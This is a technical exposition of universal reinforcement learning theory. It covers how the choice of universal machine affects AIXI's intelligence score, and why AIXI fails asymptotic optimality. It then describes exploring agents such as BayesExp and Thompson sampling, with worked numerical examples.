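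Some AIXIs score close to the minimum. The policy that minimizes expected reward under $\xi$ has the lowest possible score under $\xi$. Let $\pi$ be a table that stores this policy's actions for the first 44 steps. An AIXI that is dogmatic about $\pi$ scores within 0.01 of the minimum under $\xi$.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the examiner's mixture. In one environment, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The program for this environment has to store only AIXI's first action. If the mixture gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and $\xi$ a weight of 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

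Any computable policy can also score close to the maximum intelligence. If the mixture used to measure intelligence is dogmatic about $\pi$, the AIXI for that mixture imitates $\pi$ and gets the top score, so $\pi$ itself scores nearly as high. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that does nothing.

Scores on different machines are not completely independent. The dogmatic mixture contains $\xi$ with the weight $\varepsilon/2$, and values are never negative, so

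$$\Upsilon_{\xi'}(\pi) \;\geq\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)$$

for every policy $\pi$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a policy that scores 0.8 under $\xi$ must score at least 0.04 under $\xi'$. This corresponds to the constant in the invariance theorem for prediction, but here the constant multiplies the score, and a factor of 20 covers most of a scale from 0 to 1.

Balanced Pareto optimality also depends on the machine, since a policy has this property exactly when it has the highest intelligence score. Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike writes that his own results seriously challenge this claim, and that AIXI remains a "relative" theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of prior, until someone finds new arguments for its optimality.

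### Are the bad machines unnatural?

One could object that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind their priors unnatural, and they hope the examples will guide the search for a natural one. But it is hard to define "natural" without simply listing the machines to be excluded.

In 2005 Hutter suggested accepting only machines that an agreed reference machine can simulate with a short program. Leike and Hutter consider adding the reverse condition, that the candidate machine can simulate the reference machine with a short program. Both conditions are meant to keep out machines that make complicated and unusual environments look simple.

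The indifference prior fails the reverse condition if the agent lives long, because every ordinary program needs an $m$-bit key in front of it. For a lifetime of a thousand steps, the key adds a thousand bits. The dogmatic prior does much better, because simulating the reference machine on the dogmatic one takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, which rounds up to 4 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In the other direction, the simulating program consists of a fixed amount of code and descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy $\pi$ and the number $\varepsilon$. The description of $\pi$ is short if the policy is to do nothing.

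A rule that requires short simulations in both directions could therefore accept the dogmatic machine. Four extra bits raise the bound on a predictor's total number of errors by about six, but they can make AIXI lose half the available reward at every step, forever. Even two bits may be enough, because with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ deviating is worth at most $0.4/1.4$, or about 0.29, and the agent stays on any arm as long as it expects more than 0.4 from it. The Gödel prior in Leike's thesis disables the computable variant AIXI*tl*, and the machine behind that prior runs ordinary programs with no extra bits.

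Leike and Hutter raise the different objection that the rule only moves the choice to the reference machine. If the reference machine is dogmatic, other dogmatic machines will be close to it and therefore acceptable.

### Müller's random walk through the machines

One could avoid choosing a reference machine by letting the machines rank each other. Müller tried this for strings, not agents, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). He starts with a string $s$ of a million random bits. An ordinary machine $U_{\text{nice}}$ very probably has no short program for $s$ and gives it a probability of roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, prints $s$ when its program is the single bit 0, and when the program begins with a 1, it runs the rest on $U_{\text{nice}}$. $U_{\text{bad}}$ is also universal, and it gives $s$ a probability of more than one half.

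Simulating $U_{\text{nice}}$ on $U_{\text{bad}}$ takes one extra bit, but simulating $U_{\text{bad}}$ on $U_{\text{nice}}$ takes about a million, because $U_{\text{nice}}$ has to be given the whole string. Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to simulate in general.

He turned this idea into a random walk. The walk starts at any universal machine, which is fed a random bit. How the machine then handles the rest of its input defines a machine, and the walk moves to that one. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that bit. Machines that are easy to simulate should come up often. If each machine's share of the visits converged to a fixed positive number, these shares would form a natural probability distribution over machines. One could then average over all machines instead of choosing one.

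Müller proved that no such distribution exists. He constructed a sequence of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits and turns into an ordinary universal machine if they are all zeros, and into $M_{i+1}$ otherwise. The walk moves from $M_1$ to $M_2$ with probability $1/2$, from $M_2$ to $M_3$ with probability $3/4$, from $M_3$ to $M_4$ with probability $7/8$, and so on. The probability that it follows the sequence forever is the product of these numbers, about 0.29. Because the walk can continue along the sequence forever, the long-run probability of every machine is zero. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, since each machine mostly simulates slightly modified copies of itself.

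The walk does settle down on some restricted sets of machines. In one of Müller's examples, a particular string in the input resets every machine in the set to the same universal machine. But someone has to choose the set, and Müller showed that no choice is uniquely natural. Relabeling the outputs of all the machines in a suitable set by the same computable rule gives another set that works just as well.

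He takes this to mean that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. For example, a description of a gas may list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. Neither order is more correct, but the complexity of the resulting string can depend on the order.

This is a strong argument against a formal criterion that singles out one machine. It does not show that all machines are equally reasonable, and Müller says that $U_{\text{bad}}$ seems "quite unnatural". Even a successful ranking of this kind might not have been enough for AIXI, because it works best against machines like $U_{\text{bad}}$ that contain a long arbitrary string. A machine that is dogmatic about doing nothing contains no such string, so it is not especially hard to simulate.

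### Treating reward and punishment alike

Instead of seeking a unique machine, one can require only that the machine be fair in some particular respect. Leike and Hutter mention a 2013 proposal by Shane Legg and Joel Veness to choose a symmetric prior, so that a policy that acts at random scores exactly $1/2$. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) work out a symmetry of this kind and present it as one answer to what a good universal machine should look like.

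They allow rewards between −1 and 1, so an environment can also punish the agent. Every environment then has a mirror image in which all rewards have the opposite sign. Every agent has a mirror image too, which acts as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments. If an agent earns 0.3 in some environment, its mirror image earns −0.3 in the mirrored environment.

To make a machine symmetric, Alexander and Hutter put the keyword POS or NEG at the start of every program. After POS, the machine runs the program normally. After NEG, it reverses the sign of all rewards in the history before the program reads them, and of the reward the program outputs. An environment and its mirror image then have shortest programs of the same length, and therefore the same weight.

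On such a machine, an agent and its mirror image always have scores of equal size and opposite sign. An agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that does nothing, is its own mirror image, so it must score 0, the fixed midpoint of the scale. A score of 0 can still be close to the maximum, because a symmetric machine may give 99 percent of the weight to an environment whose rewards are always 0. All scores then lie between −0.01 and 0.01.

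Symmetry also does not protect AIXI from dogmatic priors. Suppose that $\xi$ is symmetric and that $\pi$ ignores rewards. The environment $\nu$ behaves like $\xi$ until the agent deviates from $\pi$, and gives reward 0 forever after that. Reversing the sign of every reward leaves $\nu$ unchanged, because $\xi$ is symmetric and zero has no sign, so the dogmatic mixture is symmetric too. If the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and expects more than 0.1 from continuing, deviating is still worth at most 0.091. A reward of 0 is now the midpoint of the scale rather than the worst outcome, but it is still less than the agent expects from following $\pi$.

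Alexander and Hutter also suggest that dependence on the machine "could be considered a feature", since there are many kinds of intelligence. For example, one could measure an agent's talent for chess by choosing a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. This is a sensible use of the formula, but it replaces one universal scale with a family of special tests. It also doesn't help someone who must choose a prior without knowing what the agent will encounter.

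### The subjective Bayesian reply

A subjective Bayesian would reject the search for a natural machine, because on this view an agent is rational as long as its prior beliefs are coherent and it acts on them. The dogmatic AIXI meets both conditions. It considers hell ten times as likely as the ordinary mixture, and given those odds it is right to obey, just as the agent that gave the good hypothesis a probability of 0.05 was right to play safe. A bad score under another prior means only that someone with different beliefs would expect the agent to do badly.

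The reply is consistent and supports AIXI's decision rule, but accepting it means giving up Hutter's original aim of a theory without parameters. Unlike a person who can consult existing beliefs, a designer who wants to build an agent for an unknown world must decide which machine supplies the agent's beliefs, and knowing that every coherent choice is permissible doesn't help with that decision.

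Subjective Bayesians also have a standard answer to the worry that priors are arbitrary, which is that people with different priors usually converge in their opinions as they collect the same evidence. The bounds on Solomonoff's errors support this answer for predictors that observe the same sequence. But suppose two agents both follow $\pi$, one with the mixture $\xi$ and the other with the dogmatic mixture $\xi'$. They receive the same percepts and make the same forecasts as long as they follow $\pi$, yet they disagree about what would happen if they stopped. No amount of shared experience reduces this disagreement unless a designer makes them explore more than their priors recommend.

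### What an existence proof can establish

Leike and Hutter prove that some universal priors make AIXI fail, so any guarantee that AIXI succeeds in every bandit problem must assume more about the machine than universality.

Their proofs don't show how common such machines are. Every computable policy has its own universal machine that produces a dogmatic prior, so there are infinitely many of these machines, and counting them can't show whether they are typical. Saying whether most machines are harmless requires a way to weight them. Müller tried to find such weights with a random walk, but the attempt failed.

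A machine that resembles an ordinary programming language is probably much less extreme. On such a machine, one program describes an environment that copies $\xi$ while the agent obeys $\pi$ and gives a reward of 0 forever after a deviation. Another describes an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after a deviation. The two programs need to differ in only one digit, so they probably have about the same length and weight. If they do, the two environments roughly balance, and a deviation is worth about 0.5 under this pair alone. That could be enough to draw the agent away from an arm that gives a reward of 0.2, but not from one that gives 0.6 when another would give 1.

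This is an expectation about program lengths, not a theorem, and small differences in length matter. If the program for hell is three bits shorter than the one for heaven, it has eight times the weight, and the value of a deviation under the pair drops from 0.5 to about 0.11. As long as the agent obeys, both programs predict every percept equally well, so the ratio stays at eight to one.

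## Why AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment

Even with an ordinary prior instead of a dogmatic one, AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment. Testing whether it does requires a standard that does not depend on a prior, which rules out Legg-Hutter intelligence and balanced Pareto optimality. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proposed two suitable standards, and AIXI meets neither, whatever its prior.

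### Two standards that leave out the prior

A policy $\pi$ is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{with probability 1 as } t\to\infty.$$

The difference is the agent's shortfall at step $t$: the best value still attainable from the present history, minus the value of carrying on with $\pi$. The histories are the ones that $\pi$ itself produces in $\mu$. A policy is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if only the average shortfall has to vanish:

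$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(V^*_\mu(h_{<k}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<k})\bigr) \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{with probability 1 as } t\to\infty.$$

A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the difference between strong and weak optimality with a two-armed bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability $2/3$ and the other with probability $1/3$, so the best attainable value is $2/3$. For strong optimality, the agent's probability of picking the better arm must approach 1, while for weak optimality it is enough that the share of steps on which it picks that arm approaches 1.

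Suppose an agent picks the better arm except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it tests the other one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value at each test falls short of the optimal value by at least $0.1 \times 1/3$, or about 0.033. The shortfall keeps returning to this level, so the agent is not strongly optimal. But it makes only ten tests in the first thousand steps, its average shortfall over those steps is about 0.002, and the average continues to fall. The agent is weakly optimal in this bandit.

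Neither formula contains the weights $w_\nu$, so whether a policy meets the standard does not depend on which environments are considered simple. For this reason, *AIXIjs* (2017) calls asymptotic optimality "objective and general". The standard still depends on the discount function through $V$, and this dependence matters a great deal.

*AIXIjs* recommends treating asymptotic optimality with caution. The standard sets no limit on how long an agent can take to learn to act optimally, because the time needed depends on the environment. It also counts an agent in a trap as optimal, because no other policy could do better from there.

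### AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured in his 2005 book that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments. Orseau (2010) refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. His result covers infinite-horizon agents with any static prior, meaning one that the designer fixes at the start and that changes only through Bayes' rule.

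Leike's short version of the proof uses an environment $\mu$ with two actions. Action $\beta$ gives a reward of $1/2$ at every step. Action $\alpha$ sends the agent into a long dead end, where it receives no reward. If the agent enters at step $t$, it gets out only when at most $1/t$ of the discount weight it had on entry is left. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the dead end lasts 44 steps if the agent enters at step 100 and 132 steps if it enters at step one million.

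Suppose AIXI takes $\alpha$ infinitely often in $\mu$. Each time it does so, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$, which goes to zero. By on-policy convergence, its own estimate of that value must go to zero at those steps too. But $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below the prior weight $w_\mu$. According to $\mu$, the agent could have had $1/2$ at every step by staying with $\beta$, and therefore

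$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \;\geq\; \tfrac12\, w_\mu$$

whenever the agent is about to take $\alpha$. The estimate cannot both go to zero and stay above a fixed positive number. (The proof that AIXI is incomputable ends in the same contradiction.) So there is a step $t_0$ after which AIXI never takes $\alpha$ in $\mu$ again.

Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves like $\mu$ until $t_0$, but in which $\alpha$ leads to a reward of 1 forever from then on. AIXI receives the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it still chooses $\beta$. From $t_0$ on, it earns $1/2$ at every step when it could earn 1. Its average shortfall therefore approaches $1/2$, so AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal.

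Meulemans and colleagues say that AIXI fails to converge because of a bad universal prior. That explanation fits the dogmatic priors, but Orseau's theorem is more general, since it holds for every prior over a class that contains all computable environments. A different prior may change $t_0$, and with it the environments in which AIXI misses the better reward, but there will always be some such environments.

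### Good enough

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", in which the agent eventually judges its present strategy good enough and expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. Suppose that at step 100 the agent considers only two possibilities: with probability $p$, action $\alpha$ now leads to a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise it still leads into the dead end. Trying $\alpha$ is then worth at most $p + (1-p)/100$, while staying with $\beta$ is worth at least $1/2$, so trying $\alpha$ is worthwhile only if $p$ is at least about 0.495.

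The agent has little reason to reach such a probability. There is a version of $\nu$ for every possible switching time, but the prior weights of all these versions have a finite sum, so those that switch late have very little combined weight. Every failed attempt also rules out the versions in which the better reward should already have appeared. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), the journal article that extended Orseau's result, accordingly describes AIXI's behaviour as suboptimal in a certain sense but "still the most rational one".

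Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents choose between exploring and exploiting in a principled way. AIXI does so by maximizing expected reward, but this does not guarantee that it learns to act optimally in every computable environment.

A growing horizon does not solve the problem in $\mu$. It was enough to make the agent in the earlier example try the risky action, because the agent lost only one step's reward by trying it. But in $\mu$ the dead end grows with the horizon. With the discount $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, an agent that enters the dead end at step 100 stays there for nearly 10,000 steps.

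### Strong optimality and the hidden reward

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent, including one that explores more than AIXI, can meet the two standards. They considered only deterministic computable environments. This makes their impossibility results stronger, because an agent that fails in some of these environments also fails in the larger class that includes stochastic ones. Their policies are also deterministic, meaning that each history determines a single next action.

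The theorem on strong optimality applies to every computable discount function. The agent can go up or down. In the environment $\mu$, going up gives a reward of $1/2$ and going down gives 0, so the optimal policy always goes up. A *block* is a run of steps just long enough to carry more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a block has three steps, which carry 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081 of that weight.

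Let $\pi$ be a strongly asymptotically optimal policy. If $\pi$ goes down for a whole block, its value at the start of the block is at most $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac38$. Its value in $\mu$ must approach $1/2$, so this can happen only finitely often, and there is a step $T$ after which $\pi$ never goes down for a whole block.

The second environment, $\nu$, has these rules:

1. Before step $T$, everything is as in $\mu$.
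2. From step $T$ on, going up still pays $1/2$ and going down still pays 0, until the agent has gone down for a whole block.
3. The last step of that block pays 1, and so does every later step down.

In $\nu$ the policy $\pi$ never completes a block, so its percepts are the same as in $\mu$ and it earns at most $1/2$ per step. An agent that goes down from any step after $T$ onward loses at most a quarter of the discount weight before receiving 1 forever, so its value is at least $3/4$ (0.81 when $\gamma = 0.9$). The value of $\pi$ is therefore at least $1/4$ below optimal at every step after $T$, so $\pi$ is not strongly optimal.

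The shortfall never goes away, so $\pi$ also fails the weak standard in $\nu$. Once $\pi$ stops taking long runs of the worse action in $\mu$, it can no longer find the reward in $\nu$. To find the reward whatever $T$ is, a deterministic agent must keep completing blocks forever, which repeatedly lowers its value in $\mu$. Under geometric discounting, it can still be weakly optimal if the blocks become rare enough, and Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that explores this way.

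### Computable agents and far-sighted agents

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable deterministic agent learns to act optimally in every computable environment. For any such agent, there is a computable environment that simulates its policy and gives reward only for deviating from it. The agent never deviates, so its value there is 1 below the optimum at every step. This argument does not apply to AIXI, because no program can simulate it. Orseau proved separately that AIXI also fails to learn to act optimally in every computable environment.

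The remaining theorem shows that under the discount $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal. The total weight from step $t$ on is exactly $1/t$, so half of it lies at step $2t$ or later. At step 100, for example, the agent gives steps 100 to 199 the same total weight as all later steps.

In $\mu$, going up again gives a reward of $1/2$, but going down now gives $1/4$. If the agent goes down from step $t$ all the way to step $2t$, its value is at least $1/16$ below the optimum throughout the first half of those steps. Averaged over all $2t$ steps, the shortfall is more than $1/64$. If the agent did this infinitely often, the average shortfall would not converge to zero, and the agent would not be weakly optimal in $\mu$. So after some step $T$, the agent never again goes down from a step $t$ all the way to step $2t$.

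In the matching environment $\nu$, a stretch of going down from some step $t \geq T$ to step $2t$ makes every later step down pay 1. Starting such a stretch is worth at least

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac14 + \tfrac12\times 1 = \tfrac58.$$

The agent never completes one and earns at most $1/2$, so its shortfall stays at $1/8$ or more.

The two discount functions lead to different results because they require an agent to spend different shares of its life on a thorough test. Leike shows with a similar family of environments that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that horizon is 44 steps at any age, so if the tests become increasingly rare, their effect on the average soon becomes negligible. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, every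 test takes up a fixed share of its life so far, and the average never recovers.

Lattimore later proved that linear growth of the horizon is enough to prevent any deterministic policy from being even weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. A designer might still choose a growing horizon so that the agent is not short-sighted, though, and in ergodic Markov decision processes that choice helps a Bayesian agent become optimal.

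It also does not help to drop discounting and admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, as Legg and Hutter did for their intelligence measure. According to Lattimore and Hutter, all the negative results still hold after this change, but the positive result for geometric discounting no longer does.

### What these constructions can and cannot prove

Orseau's proof and the two up/down proofs follow the same pattern. Each starts with an environment $\mu$ in which the agent settles into some behaviour. It then constructs an environment $\nu$ that gives the same percepts as long as the agent keeps to that behaviour, but gives a better reward for the behaviour the agent has abandoned. The agent cannot discover the difference, because only the abandoned behaviour would reveal it.

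These theorems rule out a guarantee over the whole class. Every policy of the relevant kind fails in some environment, but which environment depends on the policy. No single $\nu$ defeats every policy, and an agent that always goes down does very well in the up/down versions. The theorems also do not establish how often an agent would meet such an environment.

Lattimore and Hutter play down the importance of the environment that simulates a computable policy. It is about as complex as the policy, and they expect such environments to cause problems mainly in a world that is adversarial or contains other learning agents. They also note that the theorem need not apply to smaller classes of environments. For example, their exploring agent is computable in finite-state Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards, provided it has a source of random numbers.

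The complexity argument is weaker against Orseau's $\nu$, which contains no copy of AIXI. The program for $\nu$ needs only the rules of $\mu$ and the time of the switch. Any time after $t_0$ will do, so the switch can come at a round number such as $2^{100}$ if AIXI has stopped exploring by then. On an ordinary machine, this might add ten or twenty bits to the program for $\mu$. With ten extra bits, $\nu$ has about a thousandth of the weight of $\mu$, while trying $\alpha$ would be worthwhile only at nearly even odds. AIXI can therefore fail in quite simple environments, where a bad option becomes good with no sign of the change elsewhere.

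AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal refutes the claim that it eventually learns to act optimally in every computable environment, but it does not make AIXI a poor agent. Any agent that finds the reward in $\nu$ must give up some reward in $\mu$ to search for it, and AIXI makes this trade-off in the way that is best on average under its own prior. AIXI's intelligence score also depends mostly on its early steps, whereas an agent can act at random for its first million steps and still be asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter concede that in practice we usually care about more immediate behaviour.

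### Room for randomized agents

Lattimore and Hutter write in their abstract that "no agent can satisfy the strong version". Their proof covers only deterministic policies, because they define a policy as a function that gives one action for each history. Leike stresses that the theorems on strong optimality and on growing horizons hold only for deterministic policies. Cohen, Catt and Hutter read the 2011 result the same way in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), and they treat the question for randomized policies as open until their own work.

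Randomness helps because an agent can let its probability of exploring go to zero and still explore infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent never stops exploring.

In the up/down environments with $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent has to go down three times in a row. Suppose that at each step $t$ it goes down with probability $t^{-1/3}$, independently of its earlier choices. This probability is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 0.01 at step one million. The agent's expected loss in $\mu$ shrinks to zero, even in the middle of a block, because it never commits to finishing one. The chance of three steps down in a row is about $1/t$, and these chances sum to infinity. With probability 1 the agent therefore eventually completes a block after $T$, however late $T$ is, and from then on it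 can collect the reward of 1. The deterministic proof fails here because it relies on there being a last block.

This trick works for one hidden reward and a block of fixed length. An agent for all computable environments must also try every other action sequence, of any length, that might reveal something. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues constructed such an agent and proved it strongly asymptotically optimal. Their guarantee requires a bounded horizon, so it does not extend to agents with the discount $1/(k(k+1))$. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves a version of strong asymptotic optimality with a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ for an agent that keeps no explicit model of its environment.

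## Agents that explore enough to become optimal in the limit

AIXI stops exploring once it expects another experiment to lose more reward than it gains, which may happen before it has found the best reward available. Since 2011, researchers have designed agents that explore more. Most of them keep AIXI's Bayesian mixture over environments and change only the rule for choosing actions.

The simplest such rule is to act like AIXI most of the time and take a random action with a probability that shrinks to zero, such as $1/t$ at step $t$. Cohen and colleagues note that simple random exploration is enough in Markov decision processes, where the agent can meet the same state repeatedly. In other environments a situation may never recur, as with their example of a chatbot, which never returns to an earlier state as a conversation progresses.

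### Why random exploration is not enough

Suppose that action $\beta$ gives a reward of $1/2$ at every step, while $\alpha$ gives 0 and usually has no other effect. But at steps 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on, $\alpha$ opens a door, and every later step gives a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, taking $\alpha$ at one of these steps is worth 0.9, and staying with $\beta$ forever is worth 0.5. An agent that always stays with $\beta$ is therefore 0.4 short of the optimum at each of these steps.

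If the agent takes $\alpha$ with probability $1/t$ at time $t$, it takes $\alpha$ infinitely often, but its probabilities of taking $\alpha$ at the doors are only $1/1{,}024$, $1/2{,}048$ and so on, which add up to less than 0.002. Unless the agent takes $\alpha$ for some other reason, it has a more than 99.8 percent chance of missing every door.

Reducing the probability more slowly doesn't solve the problem. If the agent explores with probability $1/\log_2 t$, the doors can open at steps $2^{1{,}024}$, $2^{2{,}048}$ and so on, which gives the same sum. For every computable schedule that shrinks to zero, some computable environment has doors that open so rarely that the agent will probably miss them all.

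An agent can avoid this by never exploring below a fixed rate, but it then suffers a small permanent loss. It can also explore more when it could learn more, since $\alpha$ is informative only when a door may be open.

When the horizon is bounded, missing such rare doors hardly affects the agent's average shortfall. Random exploration can therefore be enough for weak asymptotic optimality, and one of the earliest of these agents relies on it.

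### Random bursts and a list of hypotheses

Lattimore and Hutter designed their 2011 agent for deterministic environments, where a single wrong prediction refutes a hypothesis. The agent keeps a list of all computable deterministic environments and crosses out those that contradict its history. Most of the time it takes the action that would be optimal in the first environment left on the list, but occasionally it takes a burst of random actions instead. Under geometric discounting, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable deterministic environments.

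The true environment $\mu$ has a fixed place on the list, so the agent replaces its model only finitely often. Let $\nu$ be the final model. If $\mu$ offers a higher value than $\nu$ predicts, some sequence of actions must bring more reward in $\mu$ than under $\nu$. An agent that happened to take these actions would refute $\nu$. If there are two possible actions, the probability that a random burst begins with a given sequence of three actions is $1/8$. For a sequence of any fixed length, this probability does not depend on the agent's age.

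The bursts must be frequent enough to refute $\nu$ but rare enough not to lower the average reward. Suppose a burst starts at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. If $\nu$ underestimated $\mu$ on at least one step in a hundred throughout the agent's life, the probabilities of a burst on those steps would sum to infinity, and some burst would refute $\nu$. Since $\nu$ is the final model, it can underestimate $\mu$ only on a vanishing share of steps. The agent starts about 14 bursts in its first million steps, so if each lasts 44 steps, they take up less than a thousandth of those steps.

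This works because a single wrong prediction rules out a deterministic hypothesis. In a stochastic environment, an unexpected percept may be due to chance, so the agent needs a measure of how much it would learn from an experiment.

### Information gain and BayesExp

Suppose an agent with the history $h$ goes on to see the continuation $h'$. Its *information gain* measures how far its beliefs have moved:

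$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid hh')\,\log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)}.$$

If two environments each have weight 0.5 and an experiment shows which is true, the agent gains one bit. Before the experiment, the agent can calculate only the expected gain. If it gives the environment with doors a weight of 0.01 and an environment without doors a weight of 0.99, trying $\alpha$ at a possible door has an expected gain of about 0.08 bits. Trying it at any other time has an expected gain of zero, because the result would be the same in both environments.

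Laurent Orseau proposed *knowledge-seeking agents*, which maximize a measure of information instead of reward. Leike and Hutter distinguish agents that seek information gain from agents that seek entropy, a measure of how unpredictable their percepts are. For example, each toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair has one bit of entropy but gives the agent no new information about its environment.

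Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds a knowledge-seeking component to AIXI. At each decision it does the following:

1. It calculates the largest expected information gain that any policy could bring.
2. If this exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, it follows the most informative policy for one effective horizon.
3. Otherwise, it takes AIXI's action.

The threshold falls slowly to zero, so in the environment with doors, BayesExp goes through the first door that opens after the threshold has fallen far enough below 0.08.

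Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. When the agent is not exploring, no policy is expected to yield much information. Each policy must then produce nearly the same results in all the environments that still have substantial weight. The true environment is among them, because its weight does not go to zero, so the policy that is best under the mixture is also nearly the best in the true environment.

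Exploration takes up a vanishing share of time because the agent can gain only a limited amount of information. The expected total gain cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, which is $\sum_\nu w_\nu \log_2(1/w_\nu)$. Suppose this is 10 bits and the threshold is 0.01. On average over the prior, the agent then has at most about 1,000 exploration phases, or 44,000 steps if each phase lasts 44. That is 4.4 percent of the first million steps and 0.044 percent of the first 100 million. In a particular environment $\mu$, the bound can be larger by a factor of $1/w_\mu$, but it is still finite. If the horizon grew in proportion to the number of steps taken, a single phase could take up a fixed share of the total, however late it began.

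BayesExp uses exactly optimal policies, which are generally not limit computable, so Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable variant that is still weakly asymptotically optimal. They also proved that, for finite horizons, an agent that seeks only information has the same complexity as AIXI under the recursive definition of value. Its exactly optimal policy is in $\Delta_3$, and a policy within a small loss of optimal is limit computable.

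### Thompson sampling

BayesExp explores anything that promises enough information, whether or not it could lead to more reward. A method for bandits that dates from 1933, Thompson sampling, explores only what might be optimal. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended it to any countable class of environments. Their agent repeats two steps:

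1. Draw an environment $\rho$ at random, with each environment's current weight as its probability.
2. Follow the optimal policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$, where $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks to zero.

In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, an agent that maximizes expected reward with $\gamma = 0.9$ and gives the good hypothesis A a probability of 0.05 never tries the risky action. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs draws A with probability 0.05 each round and takes the risky action when it does. If A is true and each round lasts 44 steps, the sampler discovers the reward of 1 after about 840 steps on average. If B is true, the sampler may lose a whole round of rewards by trying the risky action, because a policy can be optimal under A and still act badly after a result that A rules out.

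Leike and colleagues prove *asymptotic optimality in mean*: for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr] \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The agent may make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as the probability that it is making one at step $t$ goes to zero. The theorem requires no condition on the horizon, so it covers the discount $1/(k(k+1))$, under which no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal.

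For the proof, consider an environment $\rho$ whose weight stays above some positive number. The agent follows the optimal policy for $\rho$ again and again, so on-policy convergence applies to that policy too. If $\rho$ and $\mu$ made different predictions about it, the agent's experience would eventually reduce the weight of $\rho$. The same holds for the policy that is optimal in $\mu$. Late in the agent's life, this gives, with high probability,

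$$V^*_\mu = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu \approx V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho \leq V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho \approx V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu.$$

The left side is the best value attainable in the true environment, and the right side is the value the agent gets there by acting as if $\rho$ were true. The agent does not need to identify the true environment, because any environment it is likely to draw now leads to nearly optimal behaviour.

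Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In a counterexample developed with Stuart Armstrong, the agent gets a reward of $1/2$ each time it takes $\beta$ in its starting state. Taking $\alpha$ moves it out of that state. From there, $\beta$ brings it back with a reward of 0 for that step, while a second $\alpha$ only makes the unrewarded way back longer. In infinitely many alternative environments, the second $\alpha$ unlocks a better reward after some step $k$. The agent always has a chance of sampling an alternative that its history hasn't ruled out, which commits it to taking $\alpha$ twice. After the first $\alpha$, turning back would be worth 0.45 with $\gamma = 0.9$, but taking the second $\alpha$ is worth at most 0.405. With probability 1, the agent does this infinitely often.

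Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but the 2016 paper explicitly leaves that question open. Optimality in mean does not imply weak optimality, because the probability of a mistake can go to zero even when there is a nonzero chance that the share of time spent on mistakes does not.

Under its own prior, Thompson sampling can do much worse than a Bayes-optimal agent. Leike and colleagues give the example of a bandit with one known arm that always gives a reward slightly less than 1. Of 100 other arms, one gives 1 and the rest give nothing. If the known arm gives 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with it and loses 1 unit of reward in 100 steps. Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the other arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 50 units.

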